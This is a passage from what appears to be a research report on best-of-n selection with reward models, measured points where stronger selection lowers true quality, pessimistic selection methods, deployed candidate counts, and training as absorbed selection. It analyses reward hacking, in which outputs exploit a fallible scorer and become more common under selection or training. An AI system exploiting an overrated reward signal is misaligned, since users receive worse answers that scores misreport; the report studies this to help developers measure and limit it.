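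Answers selected by reward models with about 2, 3 and 8 billion parameters beat a single sample in all 33 comparisons. For GSM8K answers from Mistral-7B, selection by OASST, a smaller reward model, lowered accuracy by 12% in relative terms, while selection by the three larger models raised it by 22%, 58% and 64%. The models also differed in their training, so size may not fully explain the difference. A net gain at 8,192 candidates doesn't rule out a higher peak with fewer candidates.

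### Tuning selection to the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues call the setting at which true quality peaks the "hacking threshold". It exists only when true quality rises and then falls. They call the opposite pattern, in which quality falls and then recovers, "reward grokking".

They illustrate the threshold with an artificial scorer that is reliable except at the top. Let u be a candidate's percentile by score, from 0 to 1, and let its true quality be proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Quality rises up to the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the 100th. The expected quality of the best of n is then proportional to

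n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)).

On a scale where the highest possible quality is 1, a single sample averages 0.19. The average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, or about 1.6 nats of selection. It falls back to 0.19 with 156 candidates and to 0.03 with 1,000. A scorer that misjudges this much of its top range becomes harmful at a selection strength many systems could reach.

Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the threshold from a sample of answers that have both a score and a measure of true quality. It converts each score to a percentile and calculates how expected quality would change with n. It then solves for the point at which the slope is zero:

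∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true quality at percentile u. A curve has at most one such point, which makes the search easy. On a curve that declines and then recovers, however, that point is the worst setting, so a developer has to check the direction of the slope on either side.

The same approach can tune the randomness of soft best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the scorer's ranking for the top few percent. With only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% from about 50 candidates onward. A pool of 50 candidates contains a summary from the top 5% about 92% of the time, so ordinary best-of-n nearly always picks from the range where the score is misleading.

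Khalaf and colleagues also tested reward models whose errors they had not designed. A model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 general instructions, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores. The reward models used for selection had 44 million parameters and were trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels randomly wrong. Overoptimization was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less training data. The point at which stronger selection began to lower quality varied from run to run, and in some runs quality fell from the start.

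Calibration depends on a trustworthy measure of quality for the sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model that would be too expensive to run on every request. If that model misses the same flaws as the scorer, HedgeTune will set n too high. The threshold could also change with the model, the scorer or the type of request.

### Pessimistic selection

Pessimistic methods give a score less weight when it is more likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues base theirs on coverage, which measures how well the model's ordinary output already includes the good answers. For each answer, they divide its probability under a target distribution of good answers by its probability under the model. The coverage coefficient C is the average of this ratio over answers drawn from the target, so a low C means that good answers are easy to find by sampling from the model.

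Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

C/n + ε√n.

Adding candidates shrinks the first term, because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but enlarges the second, because the pool is also more likely to contain an overrated one. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 with 100 candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the second term reaches 1, which is the entire scale, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. If the scorer were ten times as accurate, the two terms would be equal at about 460 candidates instead of 100.

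This guarantee covers the worst case, so it doesn't predict when a real system's results will start to get worse. Huang and colleagues prove that some cases are about this bad, and that no choice of n lets best-of-n match the best possible method in general. But when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible method.

Their alternative discards every candidate that scores below a threshold and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far it scores above the threshold. The parameter β controls how cautious the method is. With scores from 0 to 1 and β at 0.1, no answer can become more than about 11 times as likely as in the model's own output, which limits the KL divergence to 2.4 nats however many candidates the system draws. The method therefore resembles a quantilizer, and once there are enough samples to apply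 the rule, drawing more adds no selection pressure.

In the tests on Mistral-7B with OASST, the method turned a 12% loss on GSM8K into a 4% gain and a 20% loss on MATH into a 10% gain. With the largest reward model, it reduced the gain on GSM8K from 64% to 53%. The method thus protects against a poor scorer but gives up some of the gain from a good one. These results use the best value of β for each case, which a developer would have to find by testing.

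*From Curiosity to Caution* penalizes individual answers instead. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unlike those the network trained on, so the system subtracts the error from the answer's score. With this penalty, the wrong laundry answer dropped from 1st place to 996th.

With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 candidates. The network had trained only on GSM8K, and on BigBench-Hard accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the lowest penalty worked better there, keeping accuracy at about 22%. The penalty can't correct a reward model that does more harm than good, and it could also reject a good answer for being unusual.

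Yano and colleagues keep the score unchanged and try to stop sampling before more samples lower accuracy. After at least 32 candidates, their system fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the higher one as the correct answers. If the lower one has the larger spread, the system estimates n* and stops after that many samples. The method needs no answer key. With a budget of 8,192, it used 21% to 32% fewer samples, and overall accuracy stayed nearly the same or rose slightly. On the affected problems, it recovered only part of the loss. With the Skywork 8B model, for example, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still below the peak of 16.2%.

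### The measured turning points

The table gives each turning point as a number of candidates and in nats, using the best-of-n limit. "Below" means accuracy peaked at some n smaller than the largest tested.

| Experiment and scorer | Task | Largest n | Turning point | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, OpenAI verifier | GSM8K | Over 400 | About 400 (5.0 nats) | Accuracy fell |
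| Gao and colleagues, imitations of a larger reward model | General instructions | Varied | (α/2β)² nats | Slow decline near the peak |
| Brown and colleagues, votes and reward models | Mathematics | 10,000 | None | Leveled off |
| Huang and colleagues, OASST 1.4B | GSM8K, four models | 8,192 | Below 8,192 (8.0 nats) | 3–12% worse than one sample |
| Huang and colleagues, three larger reward models | Mathematics and chemistry | 8,192 | No net loss | Better than one sample in 33 of 33 cases |
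| Khalaf and colleagues, artificial scorer | Calculated example | 1,000 | 12 or 13 (1.6 nats) | Quality from 0.68 to 0.03 |
| Khalaf and colleagues, 44M reward models | General instructions | Up to 12,600 | Varied; immediate in some runs | Varied |
| *From Curiosity to Caution*, OASST 1.4B | GSM8K | 512 | Below 512 (5.2 nats) | 79.3% to 71.5% |
| The same | MATH-500 | 512 | Below 512 (5.2 nats) | 11.5% to 8.5% |
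| The same | BigBench-Hard | 512 | Below 512 (5.2 nats) | 17.3% to 1.7% |
| Yano and colleagues, four reward models | All problems | 8,192 | None (8.0 nats) | Gains of 2.8 to 6.0 points from n = 32 |
| The same, Skywork 1.7B and 8B | Affected problems | 8,192 | About 256 (4.5 nats) | Losses of 12.6 and 11.4 points |
| The same, Skywork 4B | Affected problems | 8,192 | About 512 (5.2 nats) | Loss of 8.3 points |
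| The same, Allen Institute 8B | Affected problems | 8,192 | 32 or fewer (2.5 nats) | Loss of 13.3 points |

Selection at the same strength can help or hurt, depending on the scorer. At 8.0 nats, selecting with OASST made GSM8K answers worse than a single sample, while selecting with each of the three larger reward models in the same study still produced large gains.

### What carries over to products

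The scorers in these experiments are small by current standards, and the worst losses on whole benchmarks came from one with 1.4 billion parameters. The larger reward models did much better, and DeepSeek's proof verifier stayed reliable through a search over thousands of proofs. A company that sells a frontier model can use a model of similar ability as the judge. A turning point measured with OASST is therefore probably too pessimistic for a good modern judge on a similar task.

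The models that write the answers have also improved, which can make selection start to fail at a lower n. Yano and colleagues give score statistics for six reward models on MATH answers from Pythia-12B and the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For five of the six, their formula predicts a turning point at a much lower n for the stronger model, because its wrong answers had a wider spread of scores relative to its right ones. For the sixth, it predicts no fall with either model. Two language models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a company that upgrades the model and keeps the judge can't assume the old turning point still holds.

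Most of the experiments also used problems with a known answer. Customers ask for essays, advice and plans, for which true quality is harder to define and a judge can more easily reward length or confidence. The experiments on general instructions used another reward model as the ground truth, so they could not detect errors that both models shared.

The most important difference may be that a company can select with the same scorer it used as a reward in training. Khalaf and colleagues sampled from a model with no preference training, and the other recent experiments mostly paired language models with reward models from different developers. Training on a scorer can make outputs that exploit it much more common, which brings the turning point at fewer candidates. In the earlier example, raising the exploit's frequency from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 lowers the best number of candidates from around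 40 to two.

Training could also make selection matter less, because choosing among a model's answers helps or hurts little if nearly all of them already score close to the maximum. To find out which effect is stronger, a company would have to measure true quality at several values of n, using the trained model and a judge that wasn't used to train it.

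## Whether deployed selection is getting stronger

Between 2021 and 2026, laboratories sampled fewer candidate answers for published benchmarks and programming contests, while customers gained settings that run more agents on one request. Most of those agents divide the work among themselves, so selection pressure for customers has grown more slowly than the number of agents.

### Candidate counts since 2021

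| Date | System | Candidates | Selector | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex-S on HumanEval | 100 | Average log-probability | Laboratory |
| 2021 | OpenAI's verifier on GSM8K | About 400 at its best | Learned score | Laboratory |
| 2022 | AlphaCode | Up to 1,000,000 | Example tests, then cluster size | Laboratory |
| 2022 | PaLM-540B with consensus | 40 | Vote | Laboratory |
| 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Up to 1,000,000 | Tests, cluster size, then a scoring model | Laboratory |
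| 2024 | AlphaProof | 500 guessed answers, then a tree search | Lean | Laboratory |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | Tests, clusters and a learned score | Laboratory |
| 2024 | o1 on AIME | 1,000 | Learned score | Laboratory |
| 2024 | o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 | 6 or 1,024 | Probably a vote | Laboratory |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some benchmarks | 256 | Scoring model | Laboratory |
| 2025 | Grok 3 on AIME | 64 | Vote | Laboratory |
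| 2025 | Codex cloud | 1 | None | Default |
| 2025 | Codex cloud with `--attempts` | Up to 4 | The user | Premium |
| 2025 | Cursor 2.0 | Up to 8 | The user | Premium |
| 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Over 8,000, in rounds | The model's own reviews | Laboratory |
| 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | Up to 3,000 episodes | Lean | Laboratory |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's olympiad system | 1,800, in rounds | Judge feedback, then a model-written score | Laboratory |
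| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, main score | 1 | None | Laboratory |
| 2026 | OpenAI ultra | 4 agents | Main agent merges | Premium |
| 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 4 or 16 agents | Leader merges | Premium |
| 2026 | Grok for consumers | 4 agents (secondary report) | Agents review and merge | Default |

In programming contests, the largest candidate count fell from a million to 1,800. Where companies disclosed the counts behind their headline benchmark scores, those fell from about 1,000 in 2024 to one in 2026. Searches in mathematics did not shrink. AlphaProof Nexus could make up to 270,000 edits in search of one proof, but Lean checked whatever it found.

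On premium settings, by contrast, the maximum a customer could request rose from 8 rival patches in 2025 to 16 agents in 2026. But the 16 agents are Grok's, and their lead agent merges their work rather than only selecting from it. Among options with a documented count, the strongest pure selection a customer could request was therefore still the best of 8, at 1.20 nats.

Selection in default products shows no clear trend. Codex makes one attempt unless the user asks for more, and the evidence for the main exception, Grok's four agents, comes from a secondary report.

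Several important systems, including OpenAI's entry in the 2025 university contest and its Pro models, are missing because their makers gave no count. If companies tend to keep large counts private, the real decline in laboratory counts is smaller than it looks here.

### What falling prices could buy

Falling prices are the strongest force toward more selection. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that draws four candidates per request could draw 52 after one year and 676 after two, while keeping the quality of each candidate and its spending per request constant. If it returned the highest-scoring candidate, the limit on selection pressure would rise from 0.64 nats to 2.97 and then to 5.52, which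 is within the range where weak reward models did harm.

The projection depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, both mathematics benchmarks.

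| Yearly fall in cost | Candidates after one year | Candidates after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 13 (1.64 nats) | 42 (2.76 nats) |
| 4.7-fold | 19 (2.00 nats) | 88 (3.49 nats) |
| 13-fold | 52 (2.97 nats) | 676 (5.52 nats) |
| 24.5-fold | 98 (3.60 nats) | 2,401 (6.78 nats) |

Companies have not spent their savings on more attempts so far. OpenAI introduced multiple attempts in Codex in 2025, and the documented limit is still four, although after a year of costs falling at the 13-fold rate, the same money would pay for about 50.

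One reason is that a company saves money only if it keeps selling the same level of performance. Most companies replace their models with better ones, which can cost more. GPT-5.5, for example, cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. A customer who switches to the newer model spends the savings on a better single answer.

The supply of computing power also limits how many candidates products can generate per request. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Demand may be growing faster. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that the number of requests businesses make to large reasoning models has tripled in seven months, a pace of 6.6-fold a year. If requests grew that fast across the industry, new hardware alone couldn't support even the current number of candidates per request,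 and any increase would have to come from more efficient models.

That could change if supply catches up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models at once, or almost 2 billion on cheaper models. If there isn't enough demand for that many agents, companies may run several on each request because the chips would otherwise sit idle.

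### Better models against more candidates

For many tasks, one answer from a strong model costs less than several from a weak one. Yang, Li and colleagues (*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks and counted every call against the budget, including the calls that chose among candidates. They compared the results with single answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

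On competition mathematics, Opus solved 95% of the problems at 10.3 cents each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the inexpensive models, solved 77% at 5.1 cents each. When Flash generated three candidates and also served as the judge, it solved 87% at 17.6 cents each, so it was still less accurate than Opus and now cost more. These figures use DeepSeek's peak price. At the off-peak price, which is about half, Flash with selection would have been slightly cheaper than Opus.

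On programming problems, selection had little room to help the best model, Flash, which solved 99% with one answer at 1.3 cents. Three candidates and a judge solved 96% at 7.7 cents. Across all five models, the judge lowered accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points compared with a single answer. Most of that loss occurred because the judge often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available candidate in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests worked better still. It produced 453 correct submissions out of 500 from the same candidates, compared with 376 for the original judge, and required no model calls to make the choice.

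Selection is also limited when an agent's attempts change its environment, because the system can't run several attempts and discard all but one. For 160 such tasks that involved working with apps, Yang and colleagues had models draft several plans and carry out only the chosen one. Flash's success rate rose from 49% to 51% with four plans, while Opus reached 93% without any. Coding tools avoid the problem by giving each agent its own copy of the codebase, but a product can't easily copy a customer's inbox or reproduce how people would reply. As products do more work in environments they can't easily copy, they may have fewer chances to choose among finished results.

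The gains also shrink as the number of samples grows. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, solving each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation.

Waiting time is a smaller obstacle because the system can generate candidates at the same time, though it has to wait for the slowest. If answer times were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the slowest of 16 would take about 53% longer than a typical answer. For subscribers, usage caps matter more than waiting time. A plan that covers 400 answers a week would cover only 100 if each answer took four candidates.

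Some researchers nonetheless expect repeated sampling to remain common enough to plan for. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes it as the most common way to use extra computation at inference, and sets the computation budgets for training and sampling together. Doing so favors training a smaller model for longer than usual, because each sample from a smaller model takes less computation.

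### Parallel against sequential spending

A company can also spend extra computation on a longer chain of reasoning or on revising an earlier answer. In both cases, the model works on a single candidate answer, and the user gets the final version.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent answers with a sequence in which the model saw its earlier answers and tried again. They used models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. On the 2025 AIME, a vote among the independent answers beat the last answer of a sequence of the same length. On programming problems, using tests to choose among independent programs also beat sequential attempts.

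Gu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that only the parallel method combined its answers by vote, but applying the same vote to the sequential answers didn't raise their accuracy. The second was that the earlier answers made the prompt too long, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't lower accuracy, which was 62.2% without the code and 63.2% with it.

The third explanation, a lack of variety, fit best. Models that saw their previous answers reasoned much less and tended to repeat them. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly the same reasoning, when the correct answer was 735. When the sequential runs received better feedback, in the form of error messages from the hidden tests, two of the three models tested caught up with parallel sampling.

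This comparison matched the number of answers but not the computation, and the sequential runs used less computation because their later answers were short. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) matched tokens instead and found the opposite result. On GPQA Diamond, sequential revision by a Qwen3 model beat a parallel vote by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. The experiment forced the model to use its whole budget, which prevented the short repeat answers that Gu and colleagues saw. Multiple-choice questions may also have favored revision, since wrong votes on them often agree.

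So neither method is better in general. The UK AI Security Institute's experiment also found that splitting the budget among short runs helped much more on medical questions than on software tasks. A product that mainly does long software tasks has less reason to add candidates than one that answers difficult questions without tools.

### Stopping early and allocating by difficulty

Parallel sampling wastes much of its computation when the candidates already agree. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran many lines of reasoning at once with small Qwen3 models and collected a provisional answer from each line every 500 tokens. On average, the answer that won the final vote first took the lead 31% of the way through the longest line.

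Their system stops all the lines once the leading answer has stayed the same for several checks in a row, and drops any line whose answer keeps differing from the leading one. With the smallest model and 64 lines, it shortened the longest line by 35.8% and cut total tokens by 22.2% compared with an ordinary vote. Average accuracy on three mathematics contests was about the same, at 23.3% versus 22.8%.

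Savings of this kind don't have to reduce selection. A company could use a 22% saving to run 82 lines instead of 64, which would raise the best-of-n limit by about a quarter of a nat. With a vote, the extra lines would have little effect, because the winner would usually be the same.

Allocating samples by difficulty has a larger effect. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes the inefficiency of using the same number of samples for every question in a system. Suppose a company switches from four candidates for every request to one for the easiest 90% and 31 for the rest. The average is still four, but the average limit on selection pressure falls from 0.64 nats to 0.25, while the limit on the hard requests rises to 2.47. Correct answers are rarest on those hard requests, and a fallible selector is most likely to accept a wrong one there. Selection could therefore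 look mild from the average count even though it is much stronger on the riskiest requests.

### How much use involves parallel settings

No public figure has turned up for the share of use that goes through premium parallel settings. The nearest evidence is for reasoning modes in general, which only a small fraction of users regularly turn on, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. Parallel settings usually cost more and require another choice, so their share was probably smaller.

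Business use may look different. The threefold growth that OpenAI reports covers large reasoning models, whether or not they run in parallel. OpenAI's published data on ChatGPT messages cover only individual accounts and exclude enterprise customers and Codex, so they miss many of the people most likely to use ultra or request several patches.

If only a small share of requests use selection, it has little effect on the total number of faults that reach users. Suppose 1% of requests get the best of 16 candidates and the rest get a single sample. By the union bound, a rare exploit would appear at most 15% more often across all requests than without selection. People who use the premium setting would still see it up to 16 times as often, and they may be relying on the answers for more important work.

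### Training as absorbed selection

Training can build the effects of selection into the model, so that one sample achieves what previously required many. In the simplest method, best-of-n distillation, a developer draws n answers to each request, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model to imitate the kept answers.

Repeating this increases selection pressure quickly. Suppose a model learns to imitate the best of four of its own answers perfectly. One sample from the new model is equivalent to the best of four from the original. A second round trains on the best of four from the new model, which is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original. After ten rounds, a single sample is equivalent to the best of 4¹⁰, or about a million, which is 12.9 nats of selection pressure relative to the original model. Real training is less exact, but the developer never has to draw more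 than four answers at a time, and the finished product draws one.

Reinforcement learning does something similar with a reward. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. When a program checks the answers, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports pass@k for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, before and after GRPO on five benchmarks:

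| Attempts | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 56.1% |
| 8 | 47.4% | 61.4% |
| 16 | 55.4% | 65.7% |
| 32 | 62.7% | 69.4% |

After training, the model solved more problems in one attempt than it had before training in four attempts with a perfect selector. Training also reduced how much selection could add, with the gain from going from one attempt to 32 falling from 43 points to 27.

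### Sharpening or new abilities

If training only moved probability toward answers the model could already give, the original model would catch up with the trained one given enough attempts. In an idealized case, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem. With a factor of 16, a 20% success rate rises to 80%, which is about what a perfect selector would get by choosing from seven of the original model's attempts. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 rises only to about 1 in 625.

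Real training is less uniform. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Chen Yang, 2026) describes two AIME problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in 105 attempts at the first problem and none at the second. Before that training, a perfect selector choosing among 16 attempts would have found a correct answer to the second problem about 84% of the time.

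Such losses can make a trained model worse than the original at large k. In Chen Yang's own training runs, all four GRPO models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. The losses in the models Chen Yang examined came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which training had made the model converge on a single wrong answer. Voting would not help on those problems, since nearly all the candidates agree.

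In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traces such losses to problems that the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples answers in groups of eight, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Zhou reduced the loss by keeping the model close to its original behavior on those problems.

The reversal doesn't appear in every model. Chen Yang checked nine published models at ordinary token limits, and none showed a reliable reversal after correction for multiple tests. On 1,060 new problems with a longer limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind at large k, but two with 7 billion did not. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a small reversal in Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop that would equal one problem in a set of 30.

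In at least one case, training enabled a model to solve problems that repeated sampling had not. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 88.2% of the problems within eight attempts, compared with 85.7% within 256 attempts beforehand. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never solved and failed on one that the earlier version had solved.

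This seems to be rarer in mathematics and physics. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from whether the trained model finished within the token limit. Elsewhere, the trained models mainly gave correct answers more reliably. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to any score.

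### Low selection with strong optimization

A product that returns a single sample can still be heavily optimized. The limits in nats for deployed systems all measure distance from the model the company serves, and training may already have moved that model a long way. In OpenAI's experiments, reinforcement learning could move a model around 10 nats before quality fell, more than five times what picking the best of 16 candidates can add.

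Suppose an exploit appears once in a million samples before training, and training makes it 1,000 times as likely because the reward model overrates it. A product that returns a single sample will then show the exploit in 1 of every 1,000 answers. Without that training, the product would have to pick the best of at least 1,000 samples to show it as often. If the product also picks the best of four samples from the trained model, the rate can reach 1 in 250.

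The danger depends on what does the scoring, as it does with selection at inference. Companies rarely disclose enough about their rewards for outsiders to judge the danger.

Absorbed selection is easier to test for in one respect, because training makes the exploit more common in ordinary answers. If its frequency rises from one in a million answers to one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 answers instead of 3 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the reward model can't help them recognize the exploit, because it gives the exploit a high score.
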